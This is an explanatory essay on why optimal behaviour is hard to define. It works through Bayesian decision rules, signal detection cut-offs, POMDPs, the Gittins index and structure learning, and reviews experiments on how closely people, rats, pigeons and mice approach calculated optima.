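# Why optimal behaviour is hard to define in natural conditions

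## What must be specified before behaviour can be called optimal?

In decision theory, behaviour is optimal when no available alternative would do better on average, by a stated measure of how good the outcomes are. Vision scientists compare people with an optimum to find out how much of the information in an image they use. Behavioural ecologists use one to predict how long an animal will feed in the same place, and economists use one to describe how people choose. In all these fields, calling behaviour optimal requires a generative model and a utility function. The generative model describes, in terms of probabilities, how the situation produces what the agent observes and what follows from its actions. The utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Changing either can change which action is best, even if the agent's observations stay the same.

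An experimenter can specify what counts as optimal before the first participant arrives, but nobody can do that for a person walking down a rocky path. *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) lists what a formal account of the walker's eye movements would need: how uncertain the walker is about the ground, how much a glance would reduce that uncertainty, how reliably a foot lands where the walker aims it, and what the walker counts as a cost. An observer cannot see any of these directly.

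### One decision

The world is in some state $s$ that the agent cannot see directly: a predator is nearby, say, or it isn't. Before any evidence comes in, each state has a probability, the prior $P(s)$. The agent then observes something, $o$. The likelihood $P(o\mid s)$ is the probability of that observation if the state were $s$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each state given the observation:

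$$P(s\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'}P(o\mid s')\,P(s')}$$

The denominator only rescales the numbers so that they add up to one.

A posterior is a belief, and a belief does not pick an action. For that one also needs the set $A$ of available actions and a utility $U(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ when the state is $s$. The optimal action is the one with the highest expected utility under the posterior:

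$$a^*(o)=\arg\max_{a\in A}\;\sum_{s}P(s\mid o)\,U(s,a)$$

The optimal action is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the action's utility in each state multiplied by the probability of that state ("arg max" means the action at which the maximum occurs). Choosing this action for every possible observation gives a policy, a rule that links what the agent has observed to what it does. For a single decision, researchers also call this a decision rule. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, write the same rule with the sign reversed, so that the agent minimises expected cost. Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, use the same parts to build an "ideal observer", vision scientists' term for a theoretical device that performs a specified task as well as the available information allows.

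Now suppose a forager hears a rustle in the grass, and a rustle is twice as likely when a predator is present as when none is. Fleeing is worth 0 in either case. Staying is worth 5 if there is no predator, because the animal goes on eating, and −100 if there is one. Write $q$ for the posterior probability of a predator. The expected utility of staying is

$$5(1-q)-100q=5-105q,$$

which drops below 0, the value of fleeing, once $q$ exceeds 5/105, or about 0.048. So the forager should run even when it is 95% sure that nothing is there.

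$q$ depends on how common predators are. If one is present 2% of the time, the rustle raises the probability to $2(0.02)/[2(0.02)+0.98]$, about 0.039, and the forager should stay. If one is present 10% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.182, and the forager should flee. If one is still present 10% of the time but an encounter causes a loss of 20 instead of 100, perhaps because this predator is slow, the threshold rises to 5/25, or 0.2, and the forager should stay.

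| Prior probability of a predator | Cost of staying if one is there | Posterior after the rustle | Expected utility of staying | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.039 | +0.9 | stay |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.182 | −14.1 | flee |
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.182 | +0.5 | stay |

The evidence never changed, and the rustle has rather little effect on the decision here. With the loss at 100, it changes the best action only if the prior is between about 0.024 and 0.048. Below that range the forager should stay despite the noise, and above it the forager should have left before hearing anything.

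Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, give the general form of this choice, which comes from signal detection theory, the standard account of how to act on an ambiguous signal. Let $p$ be the prior probability of danger. The animal should flee when

$$\frac{P(o\mid \text{danger})}{P(o\mid \text{safe})}>\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{U(\text{safe, stay})-U(\text{safe, flee})}{U(\text{danger, flee})-U(\text{danger, stay})}$$

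The left side is 2 for the rustle, and the right side is 2.45, 0.45 and 2.25 in the three rows of the table. The prior and payoffs enter only as a product, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other, which makes it hard to infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour. The dilemma is common in nature. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024) models it with the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*, which gets ambiguous touch cues about predators. A missed predator may kill it, and a needless escape uses a lot of energy.

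Acting on the most probable state can be a mistake. In the second row of the table, "no predator" is by far the most probable state, but the forager should still flee. Kersten and Mamassian point out that acting on the most probable state is best when every error is equally bad. If the task is to estimate a quantity such as a distance, and the loss grows with the square of the error, the best estimate is the mean of the posterior, which can differ from the most probable value. Even estimating the state of the world has no single best answer until someone specifies how bad each error is.

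Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, consider how to choose a policy without a prior. One can rule out any policy that does worse than some other policy in every state of the world. The remaining policies each do better in some states and worse in others, and the likelihood and the payoffs don't determine which to choose. One way to decide is the minimax criterion, which picks the policy with the best worst case. A forager following it would always flee, and so never eat, because any policy that sometimes stays does badly if a predator is there. The statistician Leonard Savage criticised the criterion for this kind of pessimism, and the usual remedy is a prior.

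### Several decisions in a row

The rule above covers only a single choice. A walker on a rocky path chooses again with every step, and each choice changes both where the walker is and what the walker can see next. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by states, actions, observations and three functions. The transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The observation function $O(o\mid s',a)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means that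 the agent sees $o$ but never $s$.

Because the agent never sees the state, it has to act on its belief state $b$, its current probability distribution over the hidden states. After each action and observation it updates the belief:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}$$

This is Bayes' rule again, with one extra step. Before the agent takes account of what it observes, it works out where its action has probably taken it. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, where the third is a goal that the agent would recognise and the others all look alike. The agent starts out equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Not seeing the goal makes it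 less likely that the agent started in square 2, because the move would probably have taken it from there to the goal. A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the current state, so the agent does not need to remember its earlier actions and observations.

The best policy then follows from an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let $V_t(b)$ be the most that an agent with belief $b$ and $t$ steps left can expect to collect, with $V_0=0$:

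$$V_t(b)=\max_{a}\Big[\sum_{s}b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o}P(o\mid b,a)\,V_{t-1}(b')\Big]$$

The first sum is the expected reward of the next action. The second is the value of everything after it, averaged over the possible observations and the updated beliefs $b'$ that each would produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A greedy, or myopic, agent considers only the first sum.

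Kaelbling and colleagues use a small puzzle to show that choosing the action with the highest immediate reward can lower the total. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the reward door scores 10, opening the tiger's door scores −100, and listening scores −1 and gives the correct side 85% of the time. After any door is opened, the puzzle resets and the tiger moves to a random side. If an agent is 95% sure where the tiger is, opening the other door has an expected score of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the agent should open it if only one step is left. With two steps left, it should listen first. If it opens a door now, it won't know where the tiger is on the last step, so its best action then is to listen, for an expected total of 3.5. If it listens now, it can open a door on the last step when the sound agrees with its belief and listen again when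 it doesn't, for an expected total of about 6.1.

The horizon, the number of steps ahead the agent considers, is part of the problem's definition, and the same belief calls for different actions at different horizons. The discount factor $\gamma$ also affects which action is best. In the two-step case, opening first is worth $4.5-\gamma$ and listening first is worth $-1+7.14\gamma$, so the agent should listen if $\gamma$ is above about 0.68 and open if it is below. Kaelbling and colleagues note that discounting is equivalent to a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends after each step. An agent with more than about a one-in-three chance of being cut off after each step should therefore open immediately, but an observer who did not know about the interruptions would think it reckless.

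People seem to plan at least slightly beyond the next action. In *Multi-step planning of eye movements in visual search*, Hoppe and Rothkopf (2019) had 16 participants search irregular shapes for a target that appeared only if they looked close enough to it. Participants had time for one look in some blocks and two in others. A greedy searcher, who considers only the next look, puts the first look in the same place either way. A searcher who plans may start with a spot that covers less of the shape, because the two looks together then cover more. The experiment used two shapes on which these strategies differ and two on which they coincide. On the shapes where they differ, participants moved their first look when they had time for a second, in the direction the planning model predicts but not quite as far. Their first look did not reliably move on the other two shapes. Even with no fitted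 parameters, the planning model described the data better than the greedy model with all its extensions. The experiment tested plans of only two looks, so it doesn't show how far ahead people plan in longer tasks.

A longer horizon can even reverse a prediction. In the one-shot predator problem, more predators always make fleeing more attractive. Trimmer and colleagues model a sequence of choices instead. Their animal uses one unit of reserves at each step and gains two by foraging. It dies if it forages while a predator is there or if its reserves run out, and it must reach ten units to reproduce. As the probability of danger at each step rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the animal should wait for a stronger signal before it flees. This is because an animal that flees has to make up the lost food later, which is more dangerous where predators are common.

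The reversal disappears if fleeing uses no reserves, and waiting makes sense again if the danger is likely to pass soon. Trimmer and colleagues also add a fixed risk of death from causes such as disease, which acts much like a discount factor. The best policy then becomes more cautious as predators go from very rare to fairly common, and bolder again as they become very common. To judge whether an animal is too timid, we need to know how many such decisions it will face and what else might kill it first.

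In a sequential model, the payoffs are also calculated rather than given, because the value of a meal depends on the animal's reserves and on what it will do next. In the forager's problem, the payoffs of 5 and −100 were given. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a 2023 model of animals that listen in on other species' warnings, starts from given payoffs too and treats them as changes in lifetime fitness.

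### Optimal for which model?

The calculations so far have assumed that the generative model is correct, but it may not be. The forager might behave as if predators were around 2% of the time when the true figure is 10%. When it hears the rustle, it stays. Staying is optimal under its subjective model, the generative model that the agent itself assumes, where the expected utility is 0.9, but not under the true model, where the expected utility is −14.1. Even with the true prior, there is no predator on nine out of eleven occasions when the animal hears a rustle, so anyone who watched it once would most likely see a successful forager.

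The theory's guarantees assume that the agent has a correct model of the world. Maloney and Zhang describe the Bayesian policy as the best that any organism could achieve when the prior is correct. For sequences of decisions, Kaelbling and colleagues similarly require a correct model, from which the agent computes beliefs that match the true probabilities of the states. Without a correct model, the agent can carry out every step of the calculation properly and still do badly.

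Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner (2024), in *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, simulated agents that want to cook for guests without making them ill. Each agent can cook, wash its hands or check them. The simulation specifies separately how the world works and how the agent thinks it works, and the agent picks the best policy according to its own beliefs. Some of the agents wash and check over and over. On average, these agents underestimate the probability that washing works by 0.37, compared with 0.04 for agents without the compulsion. Repeated washing is the best policy given what they believe about washing, though it looks irrational from outside. The simulations show how a single false belief can make correct reasoning look faulty, but they don't establish that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder reason this way.

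Behaviour that succeeds without being optimal is harder to identify, because a simple rule can match the optimum in some conditions but not in others. The best-known case is catching a fly ball in baseball, for which researchers have proposed several rules of thumb, such as running so that the ball stays at a constant bearing. Rothkopf and Hayhoe review a model by Belousov and colleagues that computes how a fielder with noisy, delayed vision should run and look to catch the ball. The model contains none of the angles that the rules refer to, but its solutions obey all four of the main published rules if the fielder has time to keep watching the ball. For a long ball that comes from behind, the model predicts that the fielder will switch between watching the ball and watching the ground ahead, whereas the rules do not. A clean catch of an easy ball is therefore no evidence of whether the fielder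 is using the model's strategy or one of the rules. Maloney and Zhang conclude more generally that near-ideal performance does not show that the observer uses any Bayesian process internally.

Kersten and Mamassian note that the ideal observer for the true generative model is often too hard to calculate, so modellers simplify the task. They assume well-behaved noise, or give the observer geometrical features, whereas a real eye receives patches of light. The resulting behaviour is optimal for the modeller's version of the task, which may match neither the world nor the agent's assumptions about it.

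## How do laboratory tasks fix the optimum, and how firmly?

Experimenters avoid much of this trouble by making the situation simple enough to match the model. In a typical perceptual task, an observer watches dots drift left or right and presses one of two keys. The experimenter chooses how often each direction appears and what each answer earns, and draws every trial at random so that one trial carries no information about the next. These choices set the prior and the utility function. The likelihood is harder to determine because it depends on how noisy the observer's vision is, which the experimenter has to estimate from the observer's answers.

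*Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance* (Geisler, Burge and colleagues, 2014) sets out how to build an ideal observer for such a task. The analyst has to choose a generative model, a utility function and the input the ideal observer receives. That input could be the image on the screen, the image after the eye's optics have blurred it, or the noisy output of cells in the retina. Each choice gives a different ideal observer for the same task. Taking the input from a later stage makes a person's performance look closer to optimal, because the ideal observer then loses some of the same information. The ideal observer usually has no adjustable parameters, and it is not meant as a model of a real person.

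### Where to put the cut-off

Signal detection theory assumes that each look at the dots produces a single number $x$, the internal response, which varies from trial to trial because the observer's vision is noisy. Suppose $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean −0.5 when the dots go left and +0.5 when they go right, and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The observer's sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which here is 1. The observer answers "right" whenever $x$ is above a cut-off called the criterion.

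The best cut-off follows from the likelihood ratio, which is very simple for these numbers:

$$\frac{P(x\mid \text{right})}{P(x\mid \text{left})}=\exp\left(\frac{(x+0.5)^2-(x-0.5)^2}{2}\right)=e^{x}$$

Let $C_{\text{left}}$ be the cost of a mistake when the dots went left and $C_{\text{right}}$ the cost of a mistake when they went right, and let correct answers cost nothing. By the same rule that told the forager when to flee, the observer should answer "right" when $e^x$ is greater than the prior odds of "left" multiplied by the ratio of the costs. Taking logarithms gives the cut-off:

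$$c=\ln\left(\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{C_{\text{left}}}{C_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

If both directions are equally common and both mistakes carry the same penalty, the cut-off is 0, and the observer answers correctly on about 69% of trials. If the dots go right three times as often as left, the cut-off moves to $\ln(1/3)$, or about −1.10. The observer should now answer "right" on about 89% of trials, although the dots go right on only 75%. If a mistake on a left trial then carries three times the penalty of a mistake on a right trial, the cut-off goes back to 0.

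For an observer with a different sensitivity, the logarithm has to be divided by $d'$. Someone with a $d'$ of 2 should move the cut-off only to −0.55 when right is three times as common, because the prior matters less when the evidence is clearer. The experimenter therefore can't determine a person's best cut-off without first measuring their sensitivity.

The measurement uses two proportions. The hit rate $H$ is how often the observer answers "right" when the dots went right, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is how often the observer gives the same answer when they went left. If $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal distribution, then

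$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

An observer with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a $d'$ of 1 and a cut-off of 0. One with 84% hits and 50% false alarms also has a $d'$ of 1, but a cut-off of −0.5. Both see equally well, but the second is more inclined to answer "right". Geisler and colleagues point out that once $d'$ is known, one can also calculate how well the observer would have done with the best cut-off. These calculations assume that the noise is normally distributed and equally large for both stimuli.

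The optimum is exact, but missing it may reduce accuracy very little. When right is three times as common, the best cut-off gives 77.7% correct answers. An observer who moves the cut-off only halfway, to −0.55, still gets 76.0%, and one who ignores the dots and always presses "right" gets 75%. Because these differences are so small, an observer will have a hard time finding the best cut-off by comparing the results of different ones.

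### People and animals that come close

Maloney and Zhang review a movement task with explicit payoffs, run by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2003). A green circle and a partly overlapping red one appeared on a screen, which the participant had to touch within 700 milliseconds. Hitting green earned money and hitting red lost it, in some conditions five times as much. People can't control such a fast movement exactly, so a finger aimed at the centre of the green circle will sometimes land in the red. The best aim point is therefore further from the red circle when the person's movements scatter more or the penalty is larger. The experimenters estimated each person's scatter and used it to calculate the best aim point for each of six arrangements of the circles. People's average landing points were close to the calculated ones, with no obvious bias.

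Participants had practised the movement for several hundred trials, but without any penalty for hitting red. If they had found the right aim point by trial and error after the penalties began, their aim should have drifted towards it over the first trials, but it did not. Landing points on successive trials were also uncorrelated, although Maloney and Zhang note that the random mixing of the six arrangements may explain this. They conclude that people knew how much their movements scattered and could combine this knowledge with payoffs that were new to them.

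That conclusion may be a little strong. According to *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, the pointing studies are not very sensitive tests of what people know about their own errors. An average landing point is a single number, and people with quite different beliefs about how their movements scatter could produce the same one.

People's success also depends on the layout. With one penalty circle, the best aim point lies on the line through the centres of the two circles, which narrows the search. When experimenters added a second penalty region with a different penalty, people's aim was consistently off, pulled towards the line of symmetry. Wu, Dal Martello and Maloney (2009), in *Sub-Optimal Allocation of Time in Sequential Movements*, asked people to touch two targets in a row within one time limit. Every subject spent too long on the first movement,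 even when the second target paid five times as much. Zhang, Morvan and colleagues (2012), in *Very Slow Search and Reach*, had observers find a target among five distractors and touch it, for a reward that shrank as time passed. Most of them failed to adopt the best combination of eye and hand movements. In all these tasks, the experimenter fixed the payoffs as firmly as in the original one.

Animals can also come close to the optimum. In a task by Balci, Freestone and Gallistel (2009), which Maloney and Zhang also describe, food arrived either at one hopper after three seconds or at another after six, and a mouse had to decide when to leave the early hopper for the late one. Mice can't time three seconds exactly, so the best moment to switch depends on how imprecise their timing is and on how common the early deliveries are. On average, the mice switched within 436 milliseconds of the best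 moment. Human participants were within 172 milliseconds in a version with delays of two and three seconds.

de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, tested the cut-off itself, with four rats and four pigeons. The rats heard a chord and poked their noses into one of two ports to classify it as low or high. The pigeons pecked a key to classify shades of grey. The experimenters set how often each stimulus appeared and how often a correct answer to it earned a reward, usually kept those numbers fixed for ten sessions of about 500 trials with the rats, and then changed them.

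One pair of conditions tests the theory well. In the "rich" condition, every correct answer earned a reward. In the "lean" condition, the experimenters adjusted the frequencies and rewards so that each answer was worth exactly half as much. Halving the value of every answer does not change the best cut-off, and the rats used about the same cut-off in both conditions. By the last sessions of each condition, they were collecting about 97% of the maximum reward possible given their hearing.

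The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks because the optimum can be so flat. In the worked example above, moving the cut-off halfway earns 98% of the maximum, and always pressing "right" earns 96%. The positions of the cut-offs are more informative. The reward-maximising account explained 72% of the variation in cut-off position for the rats but only 31% for the pigeons, which de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues call "far from satisfactory".

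A simple learning rule did better for the pigeons, at 59%, and about as well for the rats, at 76% excluding one outlier. Under this rule, each reward shifts the cut-off to make the animal more likely to repeat the rewarded response, and the shift is larger when the stimulus was hard to classify. Unrewarded trials leave the cut-off unchanged. Under the conditions of this experiment, the rule tends to end up near an optimum without calculating one. The same researchers had earlier designed conditions in which animals' cut-offs moved in the opposite direction from the optimal ones. Whether an animal looks optimal therefore depends partly on which conditions the experimenter picks.

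### Do observers adopt the experimenter's numbers?

Every calculation so far has taken it for granted that the observer uses the prior and the costs that the experimenter chose. Rahnev and Denison list what researchers usually assume when they call a perceptual decision optimal:

- The internal responses follow a normal distribution and depend only on the current stimulus.
- The observer's prior and cost function are the experimenter's. Unless the experimenter says otherwise, this means that the stimuli are equally common and all errors are equally bad.
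- The observer applies the best decision rule to these quantities and can do the calculation it requires.

By this standard, any departure from the calculated behaviour is suboptimal, whatever its cause. Rahnev and Denison use the standard in their review because most studies do, but they grant that some of its assumptions must be false in some experiments. For example, people's answers often depend on previous trials, as if a random sequence had patterns in it.

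They also checked how well observers meet it in one of the simplest possible tasks. Seventeen people had judged whether a striped patch was tilted 45 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise from vertical, in four sessions of 480 trials on different days. Both tilts were equally frequent and both errors equally serious, so an unbiased observer should give each answer about half the time. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the observer favoured one answer by a statistically significant margin. Chance alone would produce about three such sessions. People who favoured "clockwise" one day tended to do so on the others. Studies that average over observers can miss these biases completely, because opposite biases cancel out.

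A statistically reliable bias can have almost no effect on accuracy. With 480 trials, giving one answer about 55% of the time is enough for statistical significance, but for the observer in the worked example, that much bias would lower accuracy only from 69.1% to about 69.0%. The reanalysis is good evidence that people's cut-offs are not where the standard assumptions imply, but the number of significant sessions doesn't measure how much accuracy people lost as a result.

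It also leaves open why people were biased. Some may always press the same key when they are unsure or weren't paying attention, which would be a faulty decision rule. A preference for one hand can't fully explain the bias, because in another data set, which tested judgements of motion, 12 of 21 participants still favoured one direction even though they learned which key meant what only after seeing the stimulus. Or the observer's internal response to one stimulus may be noisier than to the other, in which case the best cut-off is off-centre and the "bias" is correct. Rahnev and Denison suggest that in tasks where people report whether a faint signal was there, some may mind a false alarm more than a miss because reporting something they didn't see feels like lying. Their cost function would then differ from the experimenter's, and their responses may be optimal for it.

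The same uncertainty affects experiments that deliberately change the frequencies or payoffs. Observers usually move their cut-off in the correct direction but not far enough, and most studies find that they fall further short for payoffs than for frequencies. People might distort the probabilities, or they might miss the best cut-off because the optimum is so flat, but neither explains very well why payoffs should be harder. Maddox and Bohil proposed in 1998 that people want to be accurate as well as to earn rewards. This does explain the difference, because following the frequencies raises accuracy, while following the payoffs can lower it. When right trials are three times as common as left ones, moving the cut-off to −1.10 raises the worked observer's accuracy from 69% to 78%. When both are equally common but a mistake on a left trial is penalised three times as heavily, the cut-off that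 minimises the average penalty is +1.10, and accuracy falls to 61%.

### A prior from outside the laboratory

Observers can also bring to the laboratory a prior that suits their ordinary surroundings. Vertical and horizontal edges are more common than oblique ones in both woods and cities. When its measurement of a tilted line is noisy, a visual system that uses this prior should estimate the line as slightly closer to vertical or horizontal than measured.

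Suppose that the tilts of nearly upright edges follow a normal distribution around vertical with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and an observer reads a tilt of 10 degrees. If the reading has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the best estimate is $10\times 400/(400+25)$, about 9.4 degrees. If the line is so blurred that the reading's standard deviation is 20 degrees, the best estimate is 5 degrees. These corrections reduce the average squared error in the world where the observer learned the prior. In an experiment that shows every orientation equally often, the same learning biases the estimates toward vertical.

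People do show this pattern. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a review, describes an experiment in which participants compared the orientations of two displays. Each display was an array of small striped patches, with identical tilts in one kind of display and widely varied tilts in the other. The more variable displays looked closer to vertical or horizontal, by as much as 12 degrees. The experimenters worked out which prior would produce each person's errors. These priors matched well with the distribution of edge orientations that the experimenters measured separately in a large collection of photographs.

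This is persuasive because the prior was measured separately. If researchers could choose a prior freely to fit the errors, they could make almost any error look optimal. The case is less secure for the speed of moving objects. Low-contrast patterns seem to move more slowly than they do, and a prior that favours slow motion would explain why. But *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* points out that this prior is hard to check against the world, since the speed of an image across the retina also depends on how the body, head and eyes are moving. Rahnev and Denison add that later experiments have challenged the slow-motion account.

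Even for orientation, the statistics of the environment may affect the likelihood as well as the prior. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* uses the idea that the visual system represents common orientations more precisely than rare ones. If that is right, experience has changed the likelihood too, and an experimenter who assumes equally precise vision at every angle has both wrong.

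### Whose prior, and whose costs?

The person who sees tilted lines as too upright may or may not be making a mistake, depending on whose quantities define the optimum. Using the experimenter's quantities makes the optimum the same for everyone and lets researchers compare many studies. Rahnev and Denison use this definition in their review for that reason, although they would rather the field stopped testing for optimality. But this standard may be impossible to meet, because a prior built up over a lifetime may not change during an hour in a laboratory, however clearly the experimenter explains that all orientations are equally likely.

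A more lenient standard counts a departure from the optimum only if the observer could have avoided it. But it is hard to find out what people can control, and this seems to differ a lot between tasks. Körding and Wolpert (2004) secretly shifted a cursor sideways from the participant's unseen finger, by an amount that varied around one centimetre. Participants learned this new prior and relied on it more when they saw the cursor less clearly. Yet according to Maloney and Zhang, the participants' corrections implied that they thought the blurred feedback was more reliable than it was. Some visual illusions, by contrast, persist over thousands of trials in people who know about them. So before researchers can use this standard to judge whether the original behaviour was optimal, they have to run further experiments to find out which quantities an observer can change, and how quickly.

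The remaining possibility is to accept whatever prior, likelihood and cost function the observer has and judge only the decision rule. By this standard, the person with the natural-scene prior makes no mistake. But a wrong prior can reduce reward as much as a wrong rule. Rahnev and Denison give the extreme example of an observer who shuts her eyes and presses keys at random. With her eyes shut, her likelihood is the same for both stimuli. If the stimuli are equally common and both errors carry the same penalty, no rule does better than guessing, so her decision rule is optimal. She gets 50% right but could have got 69% right by looking.

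Shutting her eyes could itself be judged as a decision. A POMDP would treat it that way, since looking is an action that changes what the agent knows. Whether it was the best decision would then depend on how much she minds the effort of looking. When the dots go right three times as often as left, she can shut her eyes, press "right" every time and lose less than three percentage points of accuracy. If she is bored or tired, that loss may be worth accepting. The experimenter controls the reward for each correct answer, but not how much she minds concentrating for 480 trials.

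## What is optimal when the agent must learn how the task works?

The observer who shut her eyes knew what kind of task she was doing, though she could have been wrong about a number, such as how often the dots went right. People can also be wrong or unsure about the task's structure, meaning which variables there are and which depend on which. Learning this from experience is called structure learning. While people are still learning the structure, their best policy depends on what they have learned so far, and it can differ from the best policy for someone who knew the structure from the start. Most experimenters have used the policy of someone who already knew the structure as the standard.

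### Two slot machines

Suppose a player has two slot machines, each of which pays one coin or nothing, and doesn't know how often either pays. The machines may be independent, so that each has its own fixed chance of paying and the player learns nothing about one from playing the other. Or they may be coupled, so that on every turn exactly one would pay. Acuña and Schrater (2010), in *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making*, compare coupled machines to serving in tennis against an opponent who must guess a side before seeing the serve. If a serve to the left fails because the opponent guessed left, a serve to the right would have worked. Independent machines are more like two targets to throw a ball at, since a player who misses one learns little about how hard the other is to hit.

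Let the player start out thinking that every payout probability is equally likely. If the machines are independent, a machine with $s$ wins and $f$ losses has an expected chance of paying of $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. If they are coupled, every loss on the left machine also counts as a win for the right one:

$$P(\text{right pays})=\frac{1+s_R+f_L}{2+s_L+f_L+s_R+f_R}$$

The left machine pays with the remaining probability. Suppose the player has played the left machine once and won, and has played the right machine six times and won five.

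| Assumed structure | Quantity to compare | Left machine | Right machine | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Expected payoff | 0.333 | 0.667 | right |
| Independent, two plays left | Expected total | 1.42 | 1.50 | right |
| Independent, about 100 plays left | Gittins index | 0.910 | 0.886 | left |

With coupled machines, the player has no reason to explore, because the player learns the same thing from either one. The player should play the machine more likely to pay. With independent machines, the right machine still has the higher expected payoff, 0.75 against 0.667. But the player knows very little about the left machine. It might pay almost every time, and if it doesn't, the player can stop playing it. In a long enough game, the chance that it pays that often outweighs the difference in expected payoff.

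The Gittins index, named after the mathematician John Gittins, measures how much an uncertain option is worth when the agent can learn about it and then drop it. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain it as a comparison between each uncertain option and an equivalent certain one. For a slot machine, the index is the fixed payment per turn that the player would consider just as good as playing the machine, with the freedom to switch to the fixed payment at any time. Formally,

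$$G=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{E\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^i r_i\right]}{E\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^i\right]}$$

where $r_i$ is the payoff of play $i$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop, which can depend on the results so far. The index is the average payoff per play, with later plays counting for less, under the best such rule ("sup" means the highest value that any rule can reach or approach).

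The arithmetic is easier to follow in a puzzle called Pandora's box, which Scully and Terenin use as their main example. The agent can open boxes and then keeps one prize. One box is already open and contains 10. Opening either of the other two costs 1. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, box B contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. The index of a closed box is the value of the prize in hand at which opening the box stops being worthwhile. Solving $\frac{1}{2}(14-g)=1$ gives an index of 12 for A, and solving $\frac{1}{5}(18-g)=1$ gives 13 for B. B has the higher index, so the agent should open it first, and then open A if B is empty. The expected total after costs is 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with A. If the agent could open only one box, A would be better, with an expected total of 11 compared with 10.6 for B.

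For slot machines, the index can favour exploration quite strongly. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, tabulate its values for a discount factor of 0.99, which is equivalent to a game that lasts 100 plays on average. A machine that the player has never tried has an index of 0.870, while one that has paid on three of four plays has an index of 0.853, so the player should choose the untried machine.

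This solution assumes that the task has a particular structure. According to Villar and colleagues, the index is optimal if the agent uses one option at a time and the others stay unchanged. It also requires a constant discount factor and no final turn known in advance. Under these conditions, the agent can calculate each machine's index separately, however many machines there are. If the machines may be coupled, playing the left one changes what the agent should believe about the right one, so the agent can no longer rely on separate indices.

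### A player who isn't sure

A player who doesn't know whether the machines are coupled needs a probability for it. Call it $\phi$. The expected payoff is then a weighted average of the answers under the two structures:

$$P(\text{right pays})=(1-\phi)\frac{1+s_R}{2+s_R+f_R}+\phi\,\frac{1+s_R+f_L}{2+s_L+f_L+s_R+f_R}$$

The results also change $\phi$. The payout probabilities of coupled machines add up to one, so if both machines have paid well, they are probably independent. A player who began with $\phi$ at one half should lower it to one third after the seven plays in the example.

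This player should choose the right machine, even though the machines are twice as likely to be independent as coupled. The left machine is very slightly better if they are independent, but much worse if they are coupled. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Acuña and Schrater calculated that, with a discount factor of 0.98, the player should switch to the right machine once the player's belief that the machines are coupled exceeds about 0.04. This threshold would be 0.24 if the right machine had lost twice instead of once, and 0.5 if it had lost three times.

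If a player doesn't know whether the machines are coupled, a play that helps to show this has extra value. It would not have that value for a player who already knew. Sometimes the extra value is enough to change the optimal choice, which may even be a machine that is best under neither structure.

### What people did with the machines

Acuña and Schrater had 16 volunteers play 32 pairs of machines, for a total of 33,904 plays. Half the pairs were in a "game room" with blue machines and half in a room with yellow ones. All the pairs in one room were independent and those in the other were coupled, but the experimenters didn't tell the participants this. Each pair had new payout probabilities and stopped working at a random moment, after 48 plays on average. Participants earned money in proportion to their winnings, and the screen showed how often they had played each machine and what it had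 paid on average.

Acuña and Schrater then compared four models of the participants' choices. One learned the structure as described above. Another assumed from the start that the machines were independent, and a third assumed that they were coupled. The fourth was Q-learning, a standard method that updates an estimate of each action's value after every reward, without modelling where the rewards come from. The researchers fitted five Q-learning parameters to each participant. In the structure-learning model they could set only the initial belief in coupling, which soon stops mattering as evidence accumulates, but this model still predicted the most choices.

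After many plays of the same pair, all the models predict nearly the same thing, so Acuña and Schrater focused on plays where at least one model's prediction differed from the others. Structure learning also did best on these plays. Its predictions matched people's choices more closely in the coupled room than in the independent one.

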